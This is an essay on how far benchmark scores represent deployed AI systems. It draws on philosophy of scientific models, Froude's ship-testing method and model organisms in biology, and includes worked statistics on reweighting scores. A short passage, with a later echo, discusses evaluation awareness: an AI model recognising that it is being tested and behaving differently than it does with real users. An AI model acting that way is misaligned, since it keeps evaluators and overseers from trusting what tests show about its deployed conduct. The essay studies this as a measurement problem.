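# Benchmarks and Test Suites as Representations of Deployed AI Systems

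## What a benchmark score is taken to stand for

A benchmark, or test suite, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to measure or compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label or faults in a program to repair. Benchmarking is older than modern AI. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), computer buyers ran the same benchmark program on several machines to decide which to buy, and by 1976 there were standard libraries of mock programs for such tests. The results mattered to buyers only as a guide to how a machine would handle their own work.

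Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that technology executives now tell shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Hardly anyone's business depends on those particular questions. Shareholders care about the score because they take it to indicate how well the model will do the work that customers bring to it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that benchmarks are valuable because they serve as this kind of proxy. Nobody can test a system on every possible input, so a benchmark has to capture enough of the structure of real use to predict how the system will perform there.

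### The system in the test and the system in use

Customers use a deployed system, which is the model together with its product settings, tools, safeguards, users and monitoring. Testers instead run the model in a harness, the software around it during a test, which includes its prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits on time or cost.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two kinds of software used to test agents, which are programs that work through many steps and call tools as they go. An evaluation harness supplies the tasks, records the steps and adds up the grades. An agent harness lets a model act as an agent. According to the guide, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the agent harness together. The score therefore belongs to that combination, although people usually attach it to the model's name alone.

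Benchmarks themselves have a fairly standard anatomy. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, count four parts in a predictive benchmark, the kind that checks a model's predictions against known answers. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

- The learning problem states what the model must predict. In MNIST it receives a small grey image and must name the digit, from 0 to 9.
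- The data come in two portions, one for training models and one for evaluating them.
- A metric turns the model's answers into a number, here the share of evaluation images that it labels correctly.
- A public leaderboard ranks the models by that number.

Current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, and researchers regard it as solved.

This design goes back to the Common Task Framework, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research funder, adopted in the late 1980s after years of unkept promises about machine translation and object recognition. Researchers got public data for a concrete problem, and their models were tested on held-out data. In *50 Years of Data Science*, Donoho credits the name to the linguist Mark Liberman and regards the framework as the unappreciated reason for the success of predictive modelling. The framework let a funder check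 whether its money had produced any progress on the problem, but it did not test whether a finished product would serve its users.

### What statistics secures

A model's average score on a sample of questions is an estimate of its average on further questions from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this step beyond the raw score the generalization inference, and it has firm support.

Let the benchmark have *n* items. Write $x_i$ for an item, $y_i$ for its correct answer and $f$ for the model, and let $\ell$ be the penalty for an answer, 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The empirical error is the average penalty on the test:

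$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

A score of 80% is an empirical error of 0.20. The expected error is the average penalty over the whole source of items, where $(X, Y)$ is a fresh item with its answer:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Nobody can observe the expected error directly, since that would take an unlimited supply of items. Three conditions together justify reading the empirical error as an estimate of it:

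1. The test data are independent of the model. Training on the test items, for instance, breaks this condition.
2. The items are independent draws from one distribution.
3. There are enough items for the average to settle near its long-run value.

When these conditions hold, the law of large numbers implies that a model's average score on the test set approaches its expected score as the number of items grows. The conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones are sometimes enough. Researchers who reuse one test set for years and adapt their models to its results create a dependence between model and data. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this dependence does not necessarily invalidate the inference, but it can widen the margin of error considerably, so a reliable estimate requires more items.

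The condition most at risk today is the independence of the test set from the training data. According to statistics textbooks, the test set should be kept locked away, but machine-learning researchers, by Hardt's account, put theirs on the internet for everyone to use. Language models are now trained on huge crawls of the internet, so when evaluators run a test, they often do not know which of its questions, or near copies of them, were in the model's training data. A weaker model that has been prepared for the test may outscore a better one that has not.

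Even with all three conditions in place, one percentage can represent two different quantities. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of publication AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √*n*, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy, because only generalized accuracy has the added uncertainty of which questions happened to be included in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the broader universe.

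The wider universe in that definition consists of questions "similar" to those in the benchmark, but the formula does not ensure that they resemble the questions users ask.

In NIST's data, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems for language models. One task involves answering questions about simple tables, and the other involves judging whether logical statements are valid. The models answered any given table question more consistently than any given logic question, but their results varied more from one table question to another. The particular questions a user brings should therefore matter more for reading tables than for judging logic, even though the average scores are nearly the same.

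### An 80% that becomes 71%

In a hypothetical test, a system answers 400 of 500 items correctly, a score of 80%. The items are fresh, independent and reasonably numerous, so all three conditions hold. The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or about 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

Now suppose that half of the items are of an easy kind, which the system solves 95% of the time, and half of a hard kind, which it solves 65% of the time. The average of the two is the 80% on the score sheet. In real use the mixture is different: 20% of requests are of the easy kind and 80% of the hard kind. The success rate that users experience is

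0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65% = 19% + 52% = 71%.

That lies well outside the interval, even though the interval was calculated correctly. A bigger test would reduce only the sampling error, which is not the error that matters here. With 50,000 items in the same half-and-half mixture, the interval would shrink to roughly 79.6% to 80.4%, but it would still estimate a success rate that no user encounters.

If *p* is the share of easy requests, the success rate in use is 65 + 30*p* per cent. The same system, with the same benchmark score, could succeed on 71% of requests for one group of customers, if a fifth of their requests are easy, and 89% for another, if four-fifths are. Rankings can also reverse. A rival that solves 78% of both kinds of request scores lower than the first system on the benchmark, by 78% to 80%, but does better for the first group of customers, by 78% to 71%.

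The score in this example could be corrected by counting how often each of the two kinds of request occurs in real use and weighting the test results to match. This requires usage data and a way of sorting items that captures what makes a request hard for this system. It also assumes that real users' hard requests are no harder than the hard items in the test. None of this information is in the benchmark. It has to come from separate evidence about how test results relate to results in deployment, and adding more items to the test does not provide that evidence.

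### What the step to deployment asks

A test can differ from a deployment in more than its mixture of tasks. Anyone who reads a score as a fact about the deployed system relies on four assumptions: that the items resemble what users ask, that the tested configuration is the one users get, that the system behaves the same outside a test, and that the score measures the property the benchmark is named after.

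Some developers can check whether test items resemble actual use. Anthropic advises teams with a live product to turn user-reported failures from their bug trackers and support queues into test cases, and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start. Such a suite mostly reflects uses that went wrong, because requests that went well seldom reach a support queue. Its pass rate therefore doesn't estimate how often the product succeeds, but it is good for finding out whether known faults have come back.

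Configuration matters because the test harness sets conditions that a reader of the score may never think about, such as how many attempts count. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will pass about 98% of the time if it gets three independent attempts and only the best one counts. If all three attempts must succeed, the same agent passes about 42% of the time, by Anthropic's calculation. The 98% figure is relevant for a programmer who can try several solutions and keep whichever works, but a customer-service agent has to get it right every time. Prompts, tools and safeguards can also differ between test and product.

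The question about behaviour arises for a language model, but not for a bridge, because the model receives its test as text, and the text may contain signs that it is a test. Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it says so or acts on it. The notation above assumes that the same *f* describes the model on test items and on fresh ones. That assumption fails if the model responds differently when it detects a test, even if the test items perfectly match user requests.

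A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after, such as reasoning, common sense or coding ability. Without it, a score can overstate or understate that property. Nguyen cites a well-known finding that image classifiers recognise cows much more readily against grass than on a beach. A benchmark of cows in pastures would overstate how well these classifiers recognise cows, because they partly rely on the grass. Anthropic reports an opposite case from a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which its model Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

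*Measuring the Machine* (2026) goes further, arguing that benchmarks construct a capability through the way they define the task, so a model can do well on a tightly specified task without having a corresponding capacity outside it. Even if that claim is too strong, the practical difficulty remains. The cow classifier's score doesn't show that it relies on the grass in the background, and someone has to test it on a photo of a cow on a beach to find out.

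Official guidance has so far focused on how to run tests well. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, excludes the interpretation of results from the scope of its best-practice document on automated evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guideline of January 2026, does cover choosing objectives and analysing results. It recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every evaluation objective. Observing the deployed system would supply much of what is missing, but Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a NIST publication on monitoring AI systems after deployment, describe the best practices, validated methods and common terminology for such monitoring as still nascent.

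### Four views of the matter

Researchers disagree about how much a benchmark can represent, and most of the dispute is among four views. Hardt defends benchmarks as a way to rank models. In the image-recognition research of the 2010s, models' absolute scores changed from one data set to the next, but their order largely stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt the theory of psychological testing and require a separate argument for each use of a score, which must state its conditions and give evidence for them. Others maintain that no fixed test can replace studying a system where people use it. In a more recent approach, evaluators still use a test but sample its items from records of real use.

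## How scientific models stand for their targets

Many scientists and engineers, like people who read benchmarks, have to learn about one thing by studying another. Engineers tow model ships, economists work out what happens in imaginary markets, and biologists give a new drug to mice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) calls this practice surrogative reasoning, a term it takes from the philosopher Chris Swoyer. Someone studies a surrogate, or stand-in, to draw conclusions about a target.

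*Scientific Representation*, by the philosophers Nguyen and Frigg, begins with a shipbuilder who must choose an engine to bring a slow ocean liner up to a certain speed. A wrong guess would be expensive, so she builds a small model of the hull, drags it through a tank and measures how strongly the water resists. She then has to translate that measurement into a fact about the ship. Similarly, a confidence interval around a benchmark score covers only uncertainty in the measurement, not in the translation from the benchmark to a deployed system.

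A model can stand for something without describing it correctly. A shipbuilder who had no plans of a liner might tow an empty barrel in its place. The barrel would still be her model of the ship, but a bad one. Likewise, a benchmark score can represent a deployed system, in the sense that people use it that way, and still be wrong about the system.

### Models as mediators

In *Models as Mediators* (1999), a volume on models in physics, chemistry and economics, Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison argue that models mediate between theory and the world and are partly independent of both. Modellers draw on theory, other models and data. In the same volume, Marcel Boumans adds that economic models also incorporate mathematical techniques, analogies and policy views. Because a model neither follows from a theory nor copies the world, researchers can manipulate it to learn about either one.

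The towing tank shows why this independence makes it possible to learn from a model. In Nguyen and Frigg's example, the shipbuilder needs the tank because she cannot calculate the liner's resistance from theory. A model identical to the liner, including in size, would cost as much to test as the liner itself. A small hull is cheaper to test, and the result can still surprise her because she does not choose how strongly the water resists it. Benchmarks are informative for a similar reason, because their makers choose the tasks and the scoring rule but then have to find out which tasks a system solves.

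This independence also has a drawback, because the features that make the small hull convenient, such as its size or the still water in the tank, also make it different from the liner at sea. Morgan and Morrison focused more on what models do than on what makes a model represent one thing rather than another, and the cases in their volume were too varied for a single theory. Other philosophers have tried to develop a general theory of how models represent.

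### Likeness, inference and design

The oldest idea is that a model represents its target by being similar to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objections. Similarity usually runs both ways, but representation need not. A photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing without the wing representing the photograph. Any two things are also similar in some respect, and requiring the similarities to be relevant does not solve the problem. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that leaves a trail in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him.

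Ronald Giere repairs the similarity account by adding a user, who hypothesizes that the model resembles the target in certain respects, to certain degrees and for some purpose. This works better, but it means that the user's intention makes the model a representation, and similarity determines only whether it is accurate. Benchmark designers rely on similarity when they collect real fault reports or exam questions. The resemblance is useful, but someone still has to state which respects matter for the conclusion and check that the benchmark resembles its target in those respects.

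According to Mauricio Suárez, one thing represents another only if people use it to stand for that target and can draw specific inferences about the target from it. The inferences may be false, so a bad model still counts as a model. Gabriele Contessa objects that this does not explain where the inferences come from. Suárez replies that there is nothing deeper to find, and he compares his position to theories on which truth has no hidden nature. His account is little help to readers of benchmarks, who already draw conclusions about products from scores and need a way to tell which of those conclusions are sound.

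Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022) still explain representation through inference, but they require the inference to be scientifically justified. Among other things, the model's values must come from measurements of the target, and nothing known may defeat the inference. Many benchmark scores would fail the measurement requirement because nobody has measured the deployed system. Critics doubt that this account can explain "justified" without already assuming that the model represents its target.

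Knuuttila (2017), in *Imagination extended and embedded*, treats a model as an artefact that scientists build for a purpose and whose design lets them study certain questions. She argues against the view, which she attributes to Frigg and Nguyen among others, that a mathematical model is an imagined object and the equations merely describe it. She points out that scientists cannot read each other's minds, and that the tools they write a model in affect what they can learn from it.

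One of her examples is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and their prey. Its original equations track whole populations and are fairly easy to handle, but they can't be used to study encounters between individual animals. Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman rebuilt the model with individuals in it, which made it possible to study such encounters but also made the model more complex. A benchmark's format similarly limits what evaluators can learn from it. Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but evaluators can't use them to find out whether a system would ask the user for a missing detail.

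A good account of a model's design explains which questions its users can pursue with it, but not yet how they get from an answer about the model to a claim about the target. Knuuttila accepts that models are surrogates, and suggests that her approach might complement the imagination-based accounts if their defenders made some adjustments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sartori (2026) moves in that direction by treating models as representations while keeping what is right about the artefact view.

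### Froude's ship model

Nguyen and Frigg's DEKI account is named after its four conditions: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. They designed it for cases in which scientists exploit the differences between a model and its target. Their main example is the method that the British engineer William Froude developed for model ships in the nineteenth century.

Denotation is reference, the relation between a name and the thing it names. For example, a shipbuilder can use a block of wood to refer to a particular liner, and the tip of the block to refer to the liner's bow.

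An object exemplifies a feature if it has the feature and refers to it. A paint shop's colour card has a colour, a shape and a weight, but in the shop it is a sample only of the colour. A model ship exemplifies its resistance to being dragged through water when it is in a towing tank, but not when it is in a travel agent's window, because nobody there could learn anything about this resistance.

The key is a rule for converting features of the model into features that the user may ascribe to the target. Multiplying the measured resistance by 100 would be a key, but a wrong one. Many quantities do not follow the scale of a model: a cube with sides 100 times as long has a million times the volume. Froude saw that the total resistance $R_C$ has two main parts, friction $R_F$ and the resistance $R_W$ that a hull meets because it makes waves:

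$$R_C = R_F + R_W$$

To study friction he dragged planks through a tank in Torquay. They had various lengths and surfaces, among them varnish, paraffin wax, tin foil and bare wood. From the results he derived a formula:

$$R_F = f\,S\,V^{1.825}$$

Here $S$ is the area of hull under water, $V$ is the speed, and $f$ is a coefficient that depends on the hull's length and roughness. The shipbuilder measures the model's total resistance, uses the formula to calculate the friction, and subtracts that friction from the total to get the wave-making part.

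She also has to tow the model at the right speed, which is not the speed of the ship. Model and ship make the same pattern of waves when their speeds, $V_M$ and $V_T$, are related to their lengths, $L_M$ and $L_T$, as follows:

$$\frac{V_M}{V_T} = \sqrt{\frac{L_M}{L_T}}$$

Engineers call this running at equal Froude number, $V/\sqrt{gL}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At a scale of 1:100, the square root of the scale is one tenth, so she tows the model at 2 knots to learn about the liner at 20 knots.

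The wave-making resistance is now ready for conversion. At these corresponding speeds, Froude observed, it is proportional to the displacement $\Delta$, the quantity of water that each hull pushes away when it floats:

$$R_W^{T}(V_T) = \frac{\Delta_T}{\Delta_M}\,R_W^{M}(V_M)$$

Nguyen and Frigg call this last equation the "key". A ship 100 times as long, wide and deep as its model displaces a million times as much water.

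Suppose, with invented figures, that the model meets 1.5 newtons of resistance at 2 knots and the formula puts its friction at 1 newton. The remaining 0.5 newtons, from wave-making, become 500,000 newtons for the ship. The ship's friction must be calculated separately. The ship has 10,000 times the underwater area and ten times the speed, so its friction would be about 668,000 newtons if $f$ were the same for both hulls (in practice it varies with length). The total is roughly 1.17 million newtons. If the shipbuilder had multiplied the original 1.5 newtons by the scale, she would have got only 150 newtons. If she had multiplied it by the ratio of displacements, she would have got 1.5 million, which is 28% too high. No multiplier fixed in advance would work, because friction and wave-making resistance grow at different rates.

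In the last step, imputation, the shipbuilder ascribes the converted figure to the liner. The figure may be wrong because of an arithmetic error or because Froude's method fails for this hull. Nguyen and Frigg deliberately leave truth out of their definition, so that an inaccurate model is still a model of its target.

Millson and Risjord object that the DEKI account therefore cannot separate justified conclusions from unjustified ones. The objection fairly describes what DEKI leaves out. Nguyen and Frigg call the key "a blank to be filled" and leave the model's users to fill it, as nautical engineers did for ships. Their account identifies where users need evidence but does not supply any.

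The key that links a model to its target need not rest on resemblance. Redness is nothing like acidity, but chemists can read acidity from litmus paper because they have an established correspondence between the paper's colour and acidity. By the same reasoning, a buyer would learn more from a benchmark of artificial puzzles with a well-tested key than from a realistic benchmark without one.

### A coding benchmark without a key

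Nguyen and Frigg developed these conditions for scientific models, and applying them to AI benchmarks extends their work. An imaginary coding benchmark contains 500 faults from public software projects. The system under test edits the code, and the harness then runs hidden tests, which are short programs that check whether the software behaves correctly. The system repairs 400 of the faults, so it scores 80%.

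The tested system comes to denote the deployed product easily, perhaps too easily. The two usually share a model name, so readers take one to refer to the other without being told. Their parts also correspond. A software fault set as a benchmark task stands for a customer's request, the harness stands for the product's software, and the hidden tests stand for the colleague who decides whether to accept a repair.

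The run exemplifies the share of repairs that pass the hidden tests. It also has properties that the scoring rule does not measure, such as how readable the code is and how long the system takes to produce it.

Developers usually give no key for converting a test result into a claim about the product. When a system fixes 80% of the software faults in a test, the developer announces that it fixes 80% of software faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of DEKI allows the number to be copied this way, since a key can link a property to itself. But that is one possible key among many, and it needs as much support as Froude's equation.

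The omission is easier to miss with a benchmark score than in a shipyard. An ocean liner obviously meets far more than 1.5 newtons of resistance, so the need to convert is clear. A percentage has no units or visible scale, and 80% looks as plausible for the product as for the test. The model inside the product may also be exactly the one the developer tested, which makes conversion seem unnecessary. But everything around the model changes, including the requests it receives.

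A real key for this benchmark would have several parts. If easy faults make up half of the test but only a fifth of customers' requests, reweighting might lower the score from 80% to 71%, as in the earlier example of easy and hard items. Suppose reviewers also reject a quarter of the repairs that pass the hidden tests and all of those that fail. The rate of accepted repairs is then 0.71 × 0.75, or about 53%. These figures are invented, but a company could measure what each conversion requires. Some evaluators have fitted a relation between test results and rates in production, which is a key in the full sense. A buyer who just wants to know which of two systems is better needs only a conversion that preserves their order.

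The best defence of applying a test score unchanged to deployment is that test and deployment conditions are close enough for the difference not to matter. Nguyen and Frigg analyse this kind of reasoning with a film stunt in which a car jumps across London's half-open Tower Bridge. The stunt planner calculates the jump for a perfect sphere in a vacuum. Air resistance is zero in this model and small but positive for the real car. As air resistance shrinks towards zero, the path of a sphere in air provably approaches its path in a vacuum. At about 50 km/h air resistance has little effect, so the planner can use the simple calculation. Nguyen and Frigg call this a limit key.

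Inferring from a limiting case to the cases near it works only if the behaviour does not jump at the limit. A function that equals 2 at zero and 1 everywhere else fails this condition. Someone who evaluates it at zero and assumes the same value elsewhere is wrong about every other point, however near. An AI system that behaved differently when it recognised a test would be like this function, and making the test slightly more realistic would not necessarily bring the system's behaviour any closer to what users see.

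Even for the stunt, nobody can carry out the proof for every simplification, such as the car's shape or the surface of the bridge. Planners rely on judgement instead, and the long success of mechanical models gives them some reason to trust that judgement. Evaluators of AI systems have a much shorter record to draw on.

### Surrogates and substitutes

A key may be missing because people have looked for the connection between model and target and not found it yet, or because nobody has looked. Mäki (2009) distinguishes these situations in *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*. He calls a model a surrogate when people examine it to learn about a target, and so treat its resemblance to the target as a real question. A substitute is a model examined for its own sake, with no concern for how it relates to anything outside it. Mäki is writing mainly about economics,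 where critics have long accused theorists of caring about their models and not about the economy.

Mäki distinguishes surrogates from substitutes by whether their users try to learn about the target, not by whether the model is accurate. He counts a surrogate that turns out not to resemble its target as a weak failure, because its users at least tried to learn about it, and a substitute as a strong failure, because its users never ask whether it resembles the target.

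He also warns that the labels are open to dispute. An economist accused of working on a mere substitute can reply that the model's connection to reality is indirect, that it will become clear as the model develops, or that the work will yield tools for building better models. Researchers also divide the work of modelling, so one group may explore a model while another checks it against the world. The research community as a whole is then using a surrogate, even if the first group works only on the equations.

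For benchmarks, the distinction depends on how people use a test, so the same test can be both a substitute and a surrogate. A research team that spends a year raising its score by two points, without asking what the gain means for any user, treats the benchmark as a substitute. When the company's sales staff present that score to customers as a fact about the product, they treat the benchmark as a surrogate. Specialisation would excuse the researchers if a third group had checked how the score relates to the product. Without that check, the company is making claims about its product based on evidence only about the benchmark.

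Mäki's main example shows how hard it can be to tell surrogates from substitutes. The economist Thomas Schelling moved coins around a checkerboard to show how segregated neighbourhoods could arise among households with fairly mild preferences about their neighbours. Schelling sometimes wrote that his models only illustrated a kind of analysis, which makes them sound like substitutes. Mäki finds it plausible that Schelling meant them as surrogates and played down his ambitions to leave less room for criticism.

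### Link uncertainty

The philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the same checkerboard to argue about evidence in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. In the version Sullivan describes, a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the board still ends up segregated. The model showed at once how segregation might come about, but it could not show why any actual city was segregated until researchers had evidence that real families move for such reasons. The first tests came many years later and provided only limited evidence. In the meantime, the model had what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about.

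Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding phenomena with neural networks is a lack of evidence linking the networks to those phenomena. A common view is instead that neural networks give scientists little understanding because nobody can follow how they reach their results. Sullivan supports her argument by comparing three networks that she takes to be equally opaque.

One neural network classifies photographs of skin as healthy or as showing melanoma, a skin cancer. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so the link is strong and the network can help explain why a mole needs a biopsy. But the developers trained it mainly on white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin tones.

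A network called Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on diabetes without complications, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests in a record is little help in predicting it. That suggests the network tracks doctors' decisions to order tests as well as the diseases themselves, which weakens its link to the diseases.

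The last network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures of each of two people, it correctly picked the one who identified as gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones, and Sullivan considers the link uncertainty vast.

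The comparison is good evidence that opacity is not the whole problem, since opacity is the one thing the three networks share. The dating-site example also shows the risk of treating a high score as evidence for a particular explanation of that score.

Sullivan writes about machine-learning models of phenomena such as disease, so applying her idea to benchmarks extends it. In her cases the network is the stand-in, whereas in benchmarking the AI system is the target and its test performance is the stand-in. Link uncertainty would then be a lack of evidence connecting test performance to performance in deployment. The extension is less secure than the original in one respect, because opacity could contribute to link uncertainty. If researchers could see how a system arrives at its answers, they might learn whether it will work the same way for users, which would itself be evidence for the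 link. Opacity may therefore matter more for benchmarks than for models that classify pictures of moles.

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Sara Pernille Jensen (2026) disputes Sullivan's diagnosis, arguing that it overstates the role of machine-learning models in explanation. Jensen considers them phenomenological models, which have a sound basis in data and capture which things go together but do not explain why. In Jensen's view, the obstacle to understanding is "mechanism uncertainty", or ignorance of the causes behind the regularities in the data.

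The disagreement matters for benchmarks because the two kinds of uncertainty require different work. A company could find that its benchmark scores and the success of its products rise together over several releases. It could then use the scores to forecast success without knowing why the link holds. Such a link can fail without warning when conditions change, much as Deep Patient's predictions might if doctors began to order tests for different reasons. Someone who knew the mechanism would have a better chance of foreseeing the failure.

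Froude relied on both measured regularities and a claim about causes. The regularities were his friction formula, which he got from dragging planks, and his displacement rule, which he got from observation. The causal claim was that resistance divides into friction and wave-making. Without it, he would have had no reason to convert the two by different rules.

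## How biology and medicine check a stand-in against its target

Biologists use animals as stand-ins for people, although they have no equation like Froude's for converting a result in mice into a result in people. Doctors testing a drug often track something they can measure sooner than survival, such as heart rhythm. Some of these stand-ins have badly misled them, and both fields have developed ways to check a stand-in against its target.

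### What a laboratory animal represents

Model organisms are species that researchers study intensively in the hope that the results will apply to other species. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps an official list, which includes the mouse, the zebrafish, the fruit fly and a small plant called thale cress.

Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, distinguish what an organism is used to study from how far the results reach. They call the phenomenon under study the representational target, and the range of organisms to which researchers apply the results the representational scope. In the late 1600s Marcello Malpighi studied the lungs of frogs, which are simpler than those of mammals but have a comparable basic structure. When researchers use a frog in this way, respiration is the representational target and mammals are the scope. (Most philosophers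 of modelling would call the mammals the target.)

An organism can be well suited to studying a phenomenon even if the results apply to few other species. Ankeny and Leonelli observe that claims about scope, or how widely results apply, often rest on a sort of promissory note, because the evidence for them comes from outside the research project. The same distinction between phenomenon and scope applies to benchmarks, though a benchmark's name usually identifies only the phenomenon. If a test consists of software faults, the phenomenon is skill at repairing code, and the scope is the set of products and customers for which the result should hold.

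The biologist Jessica Bolker draws a related distinction between exemplars and surrogates, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains. An exemplar represents a whole group, as the zebrafish does when biologists use it to study how vertebrate embryos develop. Anyone who uses an exemplar has to justify treating one species as typical of a whole lineage. A surrogate, which Bolker defines more narrowly than Mäki does, stands in for one particular species or condition, as a rat may for a human patient. The rat need only match the patient in the processes that matter to the study, but in those processes it has to respond to a treatment as the patient would.

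By this distinction, a puzzle test presented as a measure of general reasoning is an exemplar, and a test that a company builds from its own customers' requests is a surrogate. The company has less to prove because it needs evidence only about its own product and customers. The makers of the puzzle test need evidence that their puzzles are typical of reasoning tasks in general.

Animals can also be useful stand-ins without resembling the target much. Doctors once used rabbits, and later the frog *Xenopus*, to test women for pregnancy. Both animals reacted to human hormones, so doctors could detect a pregnancy from the animal's response, even though neither animal was a model of human reproduction.

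### From a specimen to a wider class

Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, argue that scientists draw conclusions from a fruit fly in a different way than from equations. Vito Volterra knew exactly what his predator-prey model, now called the Lotka–Volterra model, contained because he had built it. He could see that in both the model and the Adriatic fisheries, predators multiply when prey is plentiful, and prey dwindles when predators are plentiful. From this known similarity, he concluded that the model explained why predatory fish had done well when fishing nearly stopped during the First World War.

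Nobody designed the fruit fly or fully understands it. Biologists treat it as a specimen of a wider class and infer that other members are similar. Levy and Currie call this empirical extrapolation. It requires evidence that members of the class are alike in the relevant respect, and biologists get this evidence in two main ways.

One way to check a stand-in is through circumstantial evidence. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an account of how a nerve cell fires, based mainly on experiments with the giant nerve fibre of a squid. They showed that the fibre becomes more and then less permeable, first to sodium and then to potassium. Earlier experiments had found that sodium and potassium had similar effects in cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans and the hearts of mammals. These rough similarities made it likely, though not certain, that all those tissues worked like the squid's nerve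 fibre.

Biologists also rely on shared ancestry. The colossal squid lives so deep that nobody has measured the metabolism of a live one. Rosa and Seibel, whose work Levy and Currie describe, estimated it from smaller squid of the same family. They found that the animal would need far less food than other top predators of the southern oceans, and concluded that it probably waits for prey instead of chasing it. Ancestry is a better guide to basic features, such as the mechanism of heredity, than to features that evolve quickly. It is a poor guide to bacteria, because they pass genes between lineages.

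Benchmarks have no counterpart to this second kind of evidence. The tested and deployed systems may be related through a shared model, but a test question and a customer's request did not inherit their difficulty from a common ancestor. Benchmark users therefore depend on circumstantial evidence, for instance that systems that do well on one set of coding tasks also do well on others. They can also examine the deployed system itself, but by Levy and Currie's reasoning, the benchmark would then be a guide to what to look for and no longer a stand-in.

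Other philosophers still regard model organisms as representations and apply the DEKI account to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lorenzo Sartori distinguishes broad keys from local ones. A broad key is a set of general assumptions about how an organism relates to its target, while a local key links one specific property of the organism to one of the target. Only local keys can support the claim that a model is accurate. In practice, this is close to Levy and Currie's position, because both views require evidence about the particular feature researchers want to extrapolate. For example, researchers can't assume that mice are good guides to one disease because they have been good guides to another.

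### Animals chosen for convenience

*Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience* (Kaplan, 2025) argues that neuroscientists choose animals mainly for cost, convenience and historical convention, rather than for how well they represent other species. The problem is worst when they borrow an animal from another field because it worked there and the methods for handling it already exist. Kaplan concludes that many neuroscience studies are a weak basis for extrapolation, and recommends paying closer attention to comparative data and evolution.

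Funding can reinforce such conventions. An internal NIH study found that projects using model organisms won grants at a higher rate than NIH applications overall. The choice of animals also biases the results. Jessica Bolker and Rudolf Raff argue that species that are easy to experiment on tend to lack features common in nature, such as complex life cycles. If so, findings from these species will hold for only some species.

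Standardisation has a similar drawback. Laboratories breed nearly identical mice so that other laboratories can repeat their experiments, but uniform mice in clean cages may be less representative of patients. Some researchers now reintroduce microbes to laboratory mice to make them better models. Benchmark designers face the same trade-off when they remove ambiguous questions. Graders then agree more often on which answers are correct, but deployed systems have to handle ambiguity.

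A stand-in chosen for convenience can still be useful, however. Physiologists chose the squid's nerve fibre because it was large enough to work with, and their work on it led to a celebrated result in neuroscience. Hodgkin and Huxley could extend their conclusions beyond the squid because they had separate evidence from other animals. Kaplan's criticism applies most strongly where researchers choose an animal for convenience and never collect such evidence.

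### The extrapolator's circle

Aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds that grow on food crops, cause cancer in rats. People exposed to them also get cancer more often, but that correlation might have another cause, and deliberately exposing people to aflatoxins in a trial would be unethical. The philosopher Daniel Steel uses this case in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

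The simplest approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that what holds for rats holds for people unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Its weakness is that the inference is easiest to justify when people know little about either species, because they will then know of few differences between them. In this case there was an obvious reason for doubt, because researchers had not found that aflatoxins cause cancer in mice.

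Such disagreements between species are fairly common. *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species* (Gold, Manley and Ames, 1992) compared results for rats, mice and hamsters tested under similar conditions. About 75% of the chemicals that caused cancer in one of these species also caused it in a second. Humans are less closely related to rodents than rodents are to each other, and humans live much longer. Researchers also give rodents nearly toxic doses, while most people are exposed to low doses, so researchers must extrapolate from high doses to low ones as well as from rodents to humans.

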